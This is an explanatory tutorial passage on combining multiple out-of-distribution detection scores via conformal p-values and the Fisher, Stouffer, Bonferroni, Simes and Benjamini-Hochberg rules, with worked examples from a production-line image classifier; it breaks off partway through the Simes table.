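# Combining several detection scores into one decision: Fisher, Stouffer, Bonferroni, Simes and Benjamini-Hochberg compared

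## Define the decision: several scores, one input, one alarm

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means noticing when a machine-learning model receives an input that does not come from the distribution it learned from. The model's own confidence is a poor guide, because neural networks can be very confident about images that show nothing recognisable. A detector computes a number from each input, called a score, and flags the input when the score is unusually high. Many detectors compute several scores for one input and need a rule for combining them into one decision. Statisticians faced the same problem long before neural networks, when they had several experiments on one question. Detector designers have borrowed five of their rules: Fisher, Stouffer, Bonferroni, Simes, and Benjamini-Hochberg.

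An image classifier on a production line might pass each photograph of a part through ten layers, with a detector computing one abnormality score at each layer. The operator needs a single decision from those ten scores, either to accept the classifier's answer or to pull the part and look at it. *A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig and colleagues, 2021) describes a detector that pools evidence from the whole network into one number per image. Using many layers improved its accuracy by 50% on average over single-layer versions.

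The best layer changes, so a detector that uses only one is simpler but may not be using the best one. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025), a study of intermediate layers, found that the most useful combination of layers differs between models and differs sharply between datasets. Bhuyan (2026), in *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models*, found the same with three pretrained image encoders instead of layers. The normal images were small photographs in ten classes, and performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that an abnormal image gets a more abnormal score than a normal one (0.5 is guessing). The encoder DINOv2 reached 0.963 on photographs of unfamiliar classes but only 0.568 on blurred and otherwise corrupted ones. ResNet-50 did better on corrupted images (0.981) than on unfamiliar classes (0.770). An operator who doesn't know which kind of abnormal image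 to expect therefore has reason to use both encoders.

### Scores, p-values and the two error rates

A *score* is larger when the input looks more abnormal. At layer 4 it might be the distance between the image's features and those of the nearest training image. (Some papers use scores that are larger for normal inputs; a minus sign converts them.)

The *null hypothesis* for a layer is that the image's score there comes from the same distribution as the scores of normal images. The *p-value* is the probability that a normal image gives a score at least as extreme as the observed one. If 3% of normal images score 7.2 or more at layer 4, an image that scores 7.2 has a p-value of 0.03. This is not the probability that the image is normal. *Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Magesh, Veeravalli and colleagues, 2022) points out that a large p-value does not show that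 an image is normal either. If the score is continuous, the p-values of normal images are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% of normal images have a p-value of 0.05 or less at any given layer. Nobody knows the exact distribution of normal scores, so detectors estimate it from held-out normal images.

Ten layers give ten null hypotheses. The *global null* is the hypothesis that all ten are true. It is false if even one of them is false, as when a part has an odd surface texture that shows up only at layer 2. A *combination rule* is a formula that turns an input's K p-values (here K = 10) into one p-value or decision about the global null.

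Two numbers describe how good the decision is. The *false alarm rate*, or type I error rate, is the probability that the detector flags a normal input. If it flags 50 of 1,000 normal images, the rate is 5%. *Power*, or the detection rate, is the probability that it flags an abnormal input. If it flags 800 of 1,000 abnormal images, its power is 80%. A designer can guarantee the false alarm rate with normal data alone, but power depends on what the abnormal inputs look like. Magesh and colleagues note that no theoretical guarantee of power is possible without some prior knowledge of those inputs. Designers therefore usually fix the false alarm rate in advance, often at 5%, and compare power by experiment.

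### "True positive" has two opposite meanings

Many OOD papers report these quantities as true and false positive rates, but they define "positive" differently. Haroush and colleagues treat the OOD input as the positive, as does *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025), a paper on language models. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multitesting-based Layer-wise Feature Fusion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) instead treats the normal input as the positive.

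The detector above flags 5% of normal images and 80% of abnormal ones. If OOD is the positive class, its true positive rate is 80% and its false positive rate is 5%. If normal is the positive class, its true positive rate is 95% and its false positive rate is 20%.

This causes confusion in published work. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, compared the false positive rate "at 95%" in a recent benchmark with the one in another paper and found that the same name referred to two different metrics. Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found papers that cite one another but switch between the two without explanation. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the metric as the share of OOD inputs mistaken for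 normal, but then says it indicates the model's tendency to raise false alarms, which are normal inputs mistaken for OOD. Haroush and colleagues define type I error correctly in their abstract but reverse the definition in a list of contributions. The field has still not settled on one convention, and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) again takes the normal input as the positive.

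"False alarm rate" and "power" avoid the problem because neither term requires choosing a positive class. FPR95 has "positive" in its name but is too common to drop. Here it means the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, which equals one minus the power at a false alarm rate of 5%. Lower is better, and the detector in the example has an FPR95 of 20%.

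### Flagging on any extreme score

Suppose the software on the production line flags an image whenever at least one of its ten p-values is 0.05 or less. Each layer has a false alarm rate of 5%, so a normal image passes any one layer with probability 0.95. If the layers are independent, it passes all ten with probability 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the whole detector has a false alarm rate of about 40%.

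Li and colleagues give the false alarm rate for K independent layers, each tested at level α, as 1 − (1 − α)^K. With 50 layers and α = 0.05, the rate is 92%, so the alarm would save the operator little manual inspection.

In a real network, the layers' scores are dependent because they all come from the same image. The false alarm rate would be 5% if all ten layers always gave extreme p-values on the same normal images, and 50% if their false alarms never coincided. The 40% figure is one point in this range, and the designer rarely knows where a given network falls.

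Taking the smallest p-value is reasonable, but it needs a stricter cutoff. Bhuyan uses this method and proves that the smallest of K p-values falls below a given cutoff at least as often as any single one of them, whatever the abnormal inputs look like, because the minimum can't exceed any member of the set. The same holds for normal inputs, so at a fixed cutoff the extra detections come with extra false alarms. Once the false alarm rate is held equal, the minimum is no longer guaranteed to match the best single encoder. Bhuyan sets the stricter cutoff from held-out normal images. Bonferroni's rule divides the level by the number of scores, so each of the ten layers gets 0.5% instead of 5%, and the overall false alarm rate is 4.9% if the layers are independent.

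Majority voting, like flagging on any single score, carries no guarantee on false alarms. Gupta and colleagues noted this when they included it as a baseline in their work on medical language models, where they computed a p-value at each of three layers. If each layer has a 5% false-alarm rate, at least two of the three will flag a normal input 0.7% of the time if the layers are independent, 5% if they always coincide, and up to 7.5% under the least favourable dependence. A detector that runs at 0.7% when the operator would tolerate 5% has less power than it could have.

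### Why raw scores don't add up

Scores come in different units, so if we add the ten scores and put one threshold on the total, the larger ones can overwhelm the smaller ones whether or not they carry more information. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (Reehorst and Schniter, 2025) studied an image detector that computes twelve scores per image and found that the scores can have very different distributions.

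In Bhuyan's measurements, adding mild blur and noise to normal images moved the average log-likelihood (the raw score) by about 87 for DINOv2 and by 4,171 for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 is more sensitive to corruption, which explains some of the difference, but much of it comes from a normalisation step applied to the ResNet-50 features. Without that step, the score moved by only 691, a sixth as much, while AUROC on corrupted images fell only from 0.981 to 0.926. A sum of raw scores would mostly reflect ResNet-50, the weaker of the two encoders on unfamiliar classes.

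The architecture can also affect the size of a score. A layer consists of many channels, each a separate feature map, and a total over 512 channels has eight times as many terms as a total over 64. Haroush and colleagues warn that layers with more channels would therefore dominate the result, so they first convert each layer's total into a p-value. A p-value of 0.03 at any layer means that 3% of normal images look at least this odd at that layer.

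Adding scores can fail even when they share the same units. Magesh and colleagues give an example with two independent scores that both follow a standard bell curve on normal inputs. Suppose some abnormal inputs raise the first score by one unit on average and lower the second by one. The shifts cancel, so the sum has the same distribution as on normal inputs. At a false alarm rate of 5%, a test on the sum detects 5% of these abnormal inputs, no better than flagging at random. Testing the two p-values separately, with cutoffs adjusted to keep the same false alarm rate, detects about 17%. If both scores rise by one unit, however, the sum detects about 41% and the separate tests about 32%. Converting the scores to p-values and combining them with Stouffer's rule would not help in the first case, because for these two scores the rule gives the same sum, rescaled.

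### One input with many scores, or many inputs

A day's p-values can be arranged in a grid, with one row for each of 1,000 images and one column for each of the ten layers. Combining scores reduces the ten p-values in a row to one p-value or one decision about that image. Deciding over many inputs uses the column of 1,000 combined p-values to produce a list of images to inspect.

The row and the column also differ in which errors to count. A row tests only the global null, so it can produce at most one false alarm. Down the column there are 1,000 hypotheses to test, and two more error rates become useful. The *family-wise error rate* (FWER) is the probability of at least one false rejection among all the hypotheses tested. If the detector flags one or more normal images on 8% of days, the FWER for a day's batch is 8%. The *false discovery rate* (FDR) is the expected share of false rejections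 among all rejections, where the share counts as zero if nothing is rejected. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced it as a target for control. If the detector flags ten images today and two of them are normal, today's share is 20%, and the FDR is the average of that daily share over many days.

FDR and FWER can cause confusion because both can also describe the ten layers of a single image. If the image is normal, every layer's null hypothesis is true, so any rejection is false. The share of rejections that are false is therefore one if the detector rejects any layer and zero otherwise, and its average is the probability of rejecting at least one layer. Benjamini and Hochberg prove that FDR and FWER are equal whenever all null hypotheses are true. For one normal image, both equal the false alarm rate, provided the detector flags the image whenever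 it rejects any layer.

A designer who applies a 5% FDR procedure to the layers of each image gets, at best, a 5% false alarm rate per image, not a list of alarms of which only 5% are false. If 10 of the 1,000 images are abnormal and power is 80%, the detector flags about 50 normal images and 8 abnormal ones, so about 86% of its alarms are false.

Theorems about testing many inputs also do not automatically apply to several scores from one input. Magesh and colleagues discuss a result showing that, when many inputs are tested for outliers, the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee holds if the underlying test statistics are independent. Ten scores from the same image are not independent, so the result does not cover them.

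The five rules come from both sides of this divide. Ronald Fisher designed his rule to combine tests, the task named in the title of his short note, *Answer to Question 14 on Combining independent tests of significance* (Fisher, 1948). Stouffer's rule does the same with a different transformation of the p-values. Simes also aimed at a single overall question. *A stagewise rejective multiple test procedure based on a modified Bonferroni test* (Hommel, 1988) describes Simes's procedure as a test of an overall hypothesis made up of individual ones. Bonferroni's correction serves both tasks, since it limits the FWER over many hypotheses and also tests the global null if any rejection counts as an alarm.

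The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure was designed for making many separate decisions. Simes had mentioned the same procedure as an exploratory extension of his own test, and Hommel showed that it does not always keep the FWER at the intended level when some null hypotheses are false. Benjamini and Hochberg proved that it does control the FDR for independent tests. OOD papers nevertheless apply it to the scores of one input and raise the alarm if it rejects any null hypothesis. Used this way, it is the same as the Simes test, and Reehorst and Schniter write a single formula for both. The five methods therefore give four different alarm rules for one input.

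| Rule | What it uses | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher | The logarithms of all K p-values, added up | One p-value for the global null |
| Stouffer | All K p-values, converted to bell-curve units (z-values) and added up | One p-value for the global null |
| Bonferroni | The smallest p-value, corrected for K | One p-value for the global null; over many hypotheses, a list of rejections |
| Simes | All K p-values in sorted order, with a looser cutoff at each rank | One p-value for the global null |
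| Benjamini-Hochberg | The same sorted p-values and cutoffs as Simes | A list of rejected hypotheses; for one input, an alarm if the list is not empty |

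## Turn each score into a p-value

All five rules need p-values, but a detector only produces scores. The designer converts scores to p-values with a *calibration set*, which is a collection of n normal inputs that played no part in training. The *conformal p-value* of a new input at one layer is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the new score) / (n + 1).

Suppose the production line's calibration set holds 19 photographs of good parts. Their scores at layer 4, in order, are 2.1, 2.4, 2.8, 3.0, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6, 3.9, 4.0, 4.2, 4.5, 4.7, 5.0, 5.2, 5.6, 5.9, 6.3, 7.4 and 8.1. A new photograph scores 7.0. Two calibration scores (7.4 and 8.1) are at least that large, so its p-value is (1 + 2)/20 = 0.15. A photograph that scores higher than all 19 gets 1/20 = 0.05, whether its score is 9.0 or 900.

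A detector with several scores repeats the calculation for each one, usually with the same calibration inputs. Magesh and colleagues compute 11 scores per image on the network ResNet34 and rank each one among the corresponding scores of the same 5,000 calibration images.

The added 1 is easy to get wrong. Without it, the photograph that scores 9.0 would have a p-value of 0, and the detector would flag it at any level. But one good part in 20 scores higher than all 19 calibration parts by chance, so a detector set to a 1% false alarm rate would have a rate of 5%. Haroush and colleagues add the 1 to prevent p-values of zero, but their printed formula adds it to the number of calibration scores at or below the new one and then subtracts the resulting fraction from one. An image that scores above every calibration image therefore still gets a p-value of zero. This raises the false alarm rate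 by only about 0.1 percentage points with 800 calibration images, but by 5 points with 19.

### Why a normal input rarely gets a small p-value

The guarantee depends on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the inputs is equally likely. Exchangeable variables all have the same distribution but need not be independent (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). For example, if an engineer shuffles a folder of photographs of good parts and takes the first 20, those 20 are exchangeable.

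For a new normal input, the probability that the p-value is at most t is at most t. The proof has three steps and uses the n calibration scores and the new input's score, n + 1 in all.

1. Give each of the n + 1 scores a share: the fraction of all n + 1 scores that are at least as large as it, including itself. The new input's share is its conformal p-value.
2. Collect the scores whose share is at most t, and call the smallest of them s. Every score in this group is at least s. Since the share of s is at most t, no more than t(n + 1) scores are at least s, so the group has at most t(n + 1) members.
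3. By exchangeability, the new input is equally likely to be any of the n + 1. The probability that it belongs to the group is therefore at most t(n + 1)/(n + 1) = t.

With 19 calibration photographs and t = 0.10, the group is the two highest of 20 scores, and a new good part's score is one of those two with probability 2/20.

The proof holds even if the score is poor. A random number unrelated to the image also gives valid p-values, though a detector that uses it as a score has no power. The proof also applies to each layer separately, because exchangeable images have exchangeable scores at every layer. It does not cover how the ten p-values of one image depend on each other, and the combination rules differ in their assumptions about this dependence.

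### High scores, low scores and ties

The formula treats only high scores as extreme. This suits a distance, since being very close to the training images doesn't suggest that an image is abnormal. For other scores, both high and low values can be signs of abnormality. Haroush and colleagues summarise each channel of a network by its mean or maximum activation, which an abnormal image can raise or lower. Such scores need a two-sided p-value, which is twice the smaller of the upper-tail and lower-tail p-values. The doubling is Bonferroni's correction for two tests. Haroush and colleagues leave it out of their pseudocode, which does no harm because they calibrate the combined statistic again at the end. A designer who puts the p-values straight into Bonferroni's or Fisher's rule needs the doubling.

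A two-sided p-value reduces power if abnormal inputs only ever raise the score. Suppose normal scores follow a standard bell curve and abnormal scores are two units higher on average. At a 5% false alarm rate, a one-sided test detects 64% of the abnormal inputs and a two-sided test detects 52%.

Ties are common when a score takes only a few values, such as the number of an image's ten nearest neighbours that belong to another class. The formula counts a tied calibration score as "at least as large". The proof still holds, but the p-values are larger than they need to be. Counting only strictly larger scores would be a mistake, because if all normal images had the same score, each would get the smallest possible p-value.

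Breaking ties at random recovers the loss. In *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, Deng and Fu (2026) study the p-value (A + (E + 1)U)/(n + 1), where A is the number of calibration scores strictly above the new one, E is the number tied with it, and U is a random number between 0 and 1. For a normal input, this p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, with or without ties. A photograph that scores 7.4 in the example has A = 1 and E = 1, so it gets a random p-value between 0.05 and 0.15 instead of a fixed 0.15. The drawback is that the same photograph can trigger an alarm on one run and pass on the next.

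### Which inputs may serve for calibration

The proof fails if the calibration inputs were used to train the model or fit the score. Suppose the score at layer 4 is the distance to the nearest training image. A training image is its own nearest neighbour, so its distance is zero. If the calibration set consisted of training images, every calibration score would be zero and nearly every new photograph, good or bad, would get the smallest possible p-value.

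The effect is usually milder than this. Haroush and colleagues explain that reusing training images in this way makes new images look unusual. They still calibrated on training images in their main benchmark, to stay comparable with earlier methods, and they acknowledge that this voids the guarantee. In a separate check, they calibrated the final statistic on 800 held-out images per class and inspected the p-values of 200 others. Those p-values were evenly distributed, as expected, and power did not fall substantially.

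Magesh and colleagues fitted their scores on 45,000 images and calibrated on 5,000 different ones, all from the dataset's training portion. If the pre-trained network had learned from that whole portion, the calibration images were still not exchangeable with new ones.

The calibration set should also contain the same mix of normal inputs that the detector will meet in use. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) analyses the effect of including abnormal inputs by mistake. They tend to rank highest, which raises the p-values of new inputs and reduces both false alarms and power. Removing too many unusual inputs has the opposite effect. If an engineer deletes photographs of good parts because they look odd, the detector will raise too many false alarms on similar parts.

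Some detectors rank an image only against calibration images of the same class. The true class of a new image is unknown, and Haroush and colleagues show that using the classifier's prediction instead weakens the guarantee. At level α, their bound on the false alarm rate is α × accuracy + (1 − accuracy). With a 5% level and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, the bound is 9.75%. Taking the largest p-value over all classes restores the guarantee. Grouping the calibration images by predicted class also restores it, because the new image is then exchangeable with the images in its group. Either way, n becomes the number of calibration images in one class, which may be small.

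### The smallest possible p-value

A conformal p-value computed from n calibration inputs can never be below 1/(n + 1), however abnormal the input being tested. For a single score at a 5% level, 19 calibration inputs are enough for an alarm to be possible. A rule that divides the level among many scores needs many more.

With 11 scores and a 5% level, Bonferroni's rule raises an alarm only if some p-value is at most 0.05/11, or about 0.00455. The smallest possible p-value with n calibration inputs is 1/(n + 1), so n must be at least 219. With 218 calibration inputs, the smallest possible p-value is 1/219, or about 0.00457, and the detector would never flag anything.

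Even 219 calibration inputs are a bare minimum, because Bonferroni's rule then flags an input only if its score at some layer exceeds every calibration score at that layer. Suppose an input's score at one layer is so high that only 0.2% of normal inputs reach it. If the designer knew the exact distribution of normal scores, Bonferroni's rule would always flag this input. With 219 calibration inputs, the layer triggers a flag only if none of them reaches that score, which has a probability of 0.998^219, or about 65%. With 2,199 calibration inputs, up to nine of them may reach it, and the layer triggers a flag more than 98% of the time.

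*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2022) lists the floor as a limitation of the method, especially when the evidence is strong but sparse. A better score does not lower the floor. *Beyond Validity* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) gives an example with a batch of 1,000 inputs, a calibration set of 1,000 and the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at a 10% FDR. Even a perfect score detects only 3.1% of the abnormal inputs on average if the batch contains five, but it detects all of them if the batch contains ten.

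Deng and Fu's randomised p-value has no floor, so it can trigger an alarm that a floor would block, but whether it does depends on chance. With 100 calibration inputs, an input that scores as more anomalous than all of them at one layer gets a random p-value between 0 and 1/101. This value is below 0.05/11 with a probability of 46%, so an obvious defect would trigger the alarm only about half the time.

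Randomisation also can't supply information that the calibration set lacks. Deng and Fu simulated normal scores from a standard bell curve and abnormal scores from one shifted up by 1.5 units. With one calibration set of 50, ordinary conformal p-values detected 37.1% of the abnormal inputs at the 5% level, randomised ones detected 41.9%, and exact p-values detected 44.1%. With one calibration set of 500, both kinds of conformal p-value detected 46.5%, more than the exact p-values did, because this particular calibration set gave a false alarm rate of 5.7% instead of 5%.

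### The false alarm rate of one calibration set

A false alarm rate of 5.7% is consistent with the proof, because the probability in the proof is an average over both the new input and the calibration set. Statisticians call this guarantee *marginal validity*. But an operator draws one calibration set and may use it for months. If that set contains unusually few high scores, the false alarm rate will be too high throughout.

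This risk has an exact formula if the calibration inputs are independent and the scores have no ties. Let ℓ be (n + 1)t rounded down to a whole number. A new input gets a p-value of at most t when its score exceeds the ℓ-th largest calibration score. The true false alarm rate is therefore the share of all normal inputs that score above that calibration score.

We can replace each calibration score with the share of normal inputs that score above it. These n shares are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the false alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of them. For it to lie near u, ℓ − 1 of the shares must fall below u and n − ℓ above it. Its density at u is therefore proportional to u^(ℓ−1) × (1 − u)^(n−ℓ), so it follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, with mean m = ℓ/(n + 1) and variance m(1 − m)/(n + 2).

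For a 5% level, this gives the following spread:

| Calibration inputs | Distribution of the true false alarm rate | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance that the true rate exceeds 7.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | Beta(1, 19) | 5% | 4.8 points | 23% |
| 199 | Beta(10, 190) | 5% | 1.5 points | 6.5% |
| 999 | Beta(50, 950) | 5% | 0.7 points | under 0.1% |

In all three cases the average is exactly 5%, as marginal validity requires. Nearly half of all operators with 199 or 999 calibration inputs have a true rate above 5%, but those with 999 are rarely far above it.

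The relative spread is larger at stricter levels. Bates and colleagues give it as roughly 1/√(nt), so a calibration set that is large enough for one score at 5% can be too small for 11 scores at 0.45% each. With n = 999 and a cutoff of 0.05/11, ℓ is 4 and the distribution is Beta(4, 996), which has a mean of 0.4% and a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points, half the mean. Rounding down also reduces power somewhat, since the cutoff allows 0.45% and the detector uses only 0.4%. Choosing n so that n + 1 is a multiple of 220, such as n = 1,099, avoids this loss.

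The false alarm rate measured on fresh normal inputs varies even more, because the test sample adds its own variation. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives the combined distribution, which is a Beta-Binomial. With 999 calibration inputs and 1,000 test inputs, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, so a reading of 6.5% does not prove a fault.

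### Calibration-conditional p-values

Bates and colleagues adjust the p-values so that the guarantee holds, with a chosen confidence, for the specific calibration set the operator has. With probability at least 1 − δ, the operator draws a calibration set for which a normal input's chance of getting an adjusted p-value of t or less is at most t, for every t at once. They call this *calibration-conditional validity*. With δ = 0.1, at least 90% of operators would draw a calibration set for which the guarantee holds.

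Bates and colleagues take the sorted random shares from the previous calculation and find ceilings b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ ... ≤ bₙ such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest share is below b₁, the second smallest is below b₂, and so on for all n shares. They then replace the p-value i/(n + 1) with bᵢ. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, one set of ceilings, based on a generalised version of Simes's inequality, raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.0377 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

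The smallest possible p-value is now about 4.6/n instead of 1/n. For the detector with 11 scores, 1,000 calibration inputs give a smallest p-value of 0.0046, which is just above Bonferroni's threshold of 0.05/11 (about 0.00455), so the rule can't raise an alarm. The number of calibration inputs needed rises from 219 to about 1,012.

Other ceilings spread the increase differently across p-values. The classical DKWM inequality adds the same amount to every p-value, about 0.04 in this example, which makes small p-values useless. Bates and colleagues also construct ceilings by simulation. These match the Simes version for the smallest p-values and are tighter for moderate ones, and Bates and colleagues used them in their experiments on real data.

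The power lost to the adjustment depends on the cutoff. For one score at a 5% level, the Simes version with a very large calibration set acts like an ordinary test at 3.75% or less. In the earlier example, where abnormal scores are two units higher, a test at 3.75% has 59% power, compared with 64% at 5%. The loss can be much greater when the decision depends on p-values near the floor, as when a procedure searches a large batch for a few abnormal inputs.

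Bates and colleagues measured the loss on such batches, with a target FDR of 20% and the simulated ceilings. Average power fell from 41.7% to 9.6% on a dataset of handwritten digits and from 67.9% to 61.1% on credit card fraud. On the Shuttle dataset, where the abnormal inputs were easy to detect, it only fell from 98.1% to 98.0%. In simulations with a 10% FDR target, Hennhöfer and Preisach found an even larger loss for the Simes version with 1,000 calibration inputs, where power fell from 55.7% to 0.1% at δ = 0.1. With 5,000, it fell from 60.8% to 48.1%. But with 1,000 calibration inputs, the adjustment also reduced the share of calibration sets for which the FDR exceeded its target, from 31% with ordinary p-values to at most 2%.

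A designer who will use only one cutoff can get the same confidence with a smaller correction, because the guarantee does not have to hold at every level. With 999 calibration inputs, flagging at p ≤ 0.041 instead of 0.05 keeps the true false alarm rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets. This follows from the Beta distribution, here Beta(41, 959).

Once the calibration set is fixed, Bates and colleagues' p-values for different inputs are independent, but the 11 p-values for a single image are not. Magesh and colleagues therefore warn that designers can't use the adjusted p-values here without also adjusting the cutoffs. Their method keeps the ordinary conformal p-values and divides the combination rule's cutoffs by an extra factor of 1 + ε. They then use the Beta distribution to find a calibration set large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no score's true false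 alarm rate exceeds its nominal value by more than that factor at any of the K cutoffs. With 11 scores and 11 cutoffs, this gives 121 conditions, each allowed to fail with probability at most δ/121. A smaller ε preserves more power but requires more calibration inputs.

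## Compute the five rules on the same numbers

Once every score has a p-value, each of the five rules takes only a few lines of arithmetic. Suppose the detector on the production line reads five layers, and three photographs give these p-values, sorted from smallest to largest:

- A = (0.004, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60, 0.80)
- B = (0.03, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10)
- C = (0.015, 0.018, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70)

A has one very small p-value, B has five fairly small ones, and C has two small ones. The operator accepts a 5% false alarm rate, so a rule flags a photograph if the combined p-value is at most 0.05.

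The derivations assume that the p-values of a normal photograph are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. In a real network, the p-values from different layers are not independent, and only Bonferroni's rule keeps its guarantee however the p-values depend on each other. In the formulas, p(1) is the smallest of the K p-values, p(2) the second smallest, and p(K) the largest.

### Fisher: multiply the p-values

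Ronald Fisher seems to have introduced his rule in the 1932 edition of his textbook *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, according to Cousins's *Annotated Bibliography of Some Papers on Combining Significances or p-values* (2008). Fisher had in mind a group of tests of which few or none are significant alone, but whose p-values are lower overall than chance would usually make them. His combined test uses the product of the p-values. Karl Pearson proposed the same test independently in 1933 and learned of Fisher's version only after the printer had typeset his paper.

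The product is not itself a p-value. Two p-values of 0.2 have a product of 0.04, but a normal input gives a product that small about 17% of the time. Fisher's statistic corrects for this by using logarithms:

F = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ... + ln p_K)

Its distribution for a normal input follows in two steps.

1. For a single p-value, −2 ln p exceeds x exactly when p is below e^(−x/2). A uniform p-value does this with probability e^(−x/2), which is the upper tail of the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. (A chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom is a sum of d squared independent standard normal variables.)
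2. When we add independent chi-squared variables, their degrees of freedom add too. F therefore has a chi-squared distribution with 2K degrees of freedom.

The combined p-value is the probability that such a variable is at least as large as F. Because 2K is even, this probability has a simple formula. If P is the product of the p-values and L = −ln P, then

p = P × (1 + L + L²/2! + ... + L^(K−1)/(K−1)!)

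For photograph A, the product is 0.0002592, so L is 8.258 and F is 16.52. The bracket is 1 + 8.26 + 34.10 + 93.86 + 193.76, or about 331. The combined p-value is 0.0002592 × 331 = 0.086, so Fisher's rule does not flag A. The same steps give F = 28.29 and a p-value of 0.0016 for B, and F = 20.00 and a p-value of 0.029 for C. The rule flags both. With five scores, Fisher's rule flags any photograph whose product is at most 0.000106.

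Adding chi-squared values is equivalent to multiplying p-values only when each chi-squared value has 2 degrees of freedom. Some users have treated the choice of 2 as a matter of convenience, and Wallis (1942), as summarised by Cousins, objected strongly for this reason.

### Stouffer: add z-values

Stouffer's rule first appeared in a footnote in *The American Soldier* (1949), by the sociologist Samuel Stouffer and his co-workers. They added three z-values and divided the sum by √3 to test whether men with a better attitude to the army had a better chance of promotion.

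A z-value is the point on the standard bell curve with an upper-tail probability of p. In symbols, z = Φ⁻¹(1 − p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most x. A p-value of 0.05 becomes 1.645, one of 0.5 becomes 0, and one of 0.95 becomes −1.645. The combined z-value is

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + ... + z_K) / √K

and the combined p-value is 1 − Φ(Z). For a normal input, each zᵢ is a standard normal variable with variance 1. The sum of K independent ones is normal with variance K, and dividing by √K brings the variance back to 1.

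| Set | z-values | Sum | Z = sum/√5 | Combined p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.652, 0.524, 0.126, −0.253, −0.842 | 2.207 | 0.987 | 0.16 |
| B | 1.881, 1.645, 1.555, 1.405, 1.282 | 7.767 | 3.474 | 0.0003 |
| C | 2.170, 2.097, 0.253, −0.253, −0.524 | 3.743 | 1.674 | 0.047 |

Stouffer's rule flags B easily, flags C narrowly and lets A pass.

In Stouffer's rule, a p-value above 0.5 has a negative z-value and counts against an alarm. *Choosing Between Methods of Combining p-values* (2017) gives the extreme case, where p-values of 0 and 1 combine to 0.5. Fisher's rule lacks this symmetry, so it combines 0.01 and 0.99 to 0.056, while Stouffer's gives 0.50.

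A conformal p-value equals exactly 1 when every calibration score is at least as large as the new one. Its z-value in Stouffer's method is then minus infinity, so the detector cannot flag the photograph whatever the other four layers show. Replacing 1 with n/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration scores, avoids the problem and changes the false alarm rate only slightly if n is large.

Stouffer's rule also extends easily to weights. If layer i has weight wᵢ, the combined value is

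Z = (w₁z₁ + ... + w_K z_K) / √(w₁² + ... + w_K²)

The denominator again gives Z a variance of 1. Cousins credits this version to Mosteller and Bush (1954) and to Lipták (1958), who advised choosing weights that reflect each test's efficiency. When the tests come from experiments of different sizes, the weight is often the square root of the sample size. Layers of a network have no such natural weights, so the designer must judge which layers are most informative.

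The weights can change the decision. If the layer with the p-value of 0.004 in set A has weight 2 and the others have weight 1, Z rises to 4.859/√8 = 1.718 and the combined p-value falls from 0.16 to 0.043, which is low enough to raise an alarm. If the layer with the p-value of 0.80 has weight 2 instead, the combined p-value is 0.31. The designer must fix the weights before looking at the photograph's p-values, because the derivation assumes the weights are constants.

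### Bonferroni: multiply the smallest p-value by K

Bonferroni's rule takes its name from the Italian mathematician Carlo Emilio Bonferroni, who published the inequalities behind it in 1936. The simplest of them is older, and statisticians also call it Boole's inequality or the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. The combined p-value is

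p = K × p(1), or 1 if that is larger

The Bonferroni combined p-value is at most α exactly when some p-value is at most α/K. For a normal input, each of the K p-values is that low with probability at most α/K, so the probability that at least one of them is that low is at most K × α/K = α. The proof only adds probabilities, so it doesn't require the p-values to be independent.

The results are 5 × 0.004 = 0.02 for A, 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 for B and 5 × 0.015 = 0.075 for C. Bonferroni's rule flags only A.

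If the p-values are independent, the bound is slightly loose, and Tippett's rule (1931) gives the exact p-value, 1 − (1 − p(1))^K. This is 0.0198, 0.141 and 0.073 for the three sets, which changes none of the decisions.

### Simes: give each rank its own cutoff

Bonferroni's rule uses only the smallest p-value. In set C the second smallest is 0.018, which is almost as surprising as the smallest, but the result would be the same if it were 0.9.

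Statisticians removed this limitation in three steps, which Hommel describes. Rüger (1978) compared the k-th smallest p-value with kα/K, but the user had to choose k before seeing the data. Hommel (1983) allowed every k at once and paid for it by dividing all the cutoffs by the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/K. Simes (1986) dropped the divisor, which gives a more powerful test that no longer holds its level under every possible dependence. His test flags an input if p(i) ≤ iα/K for at least one rank i. The combined p-value is

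p = the smallest of K × p(i)/i, over i = 1, ..., K

| Rank i | A: 5p(i)/i | B: 5p(i)/i | C: 5p(i)/i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.667 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
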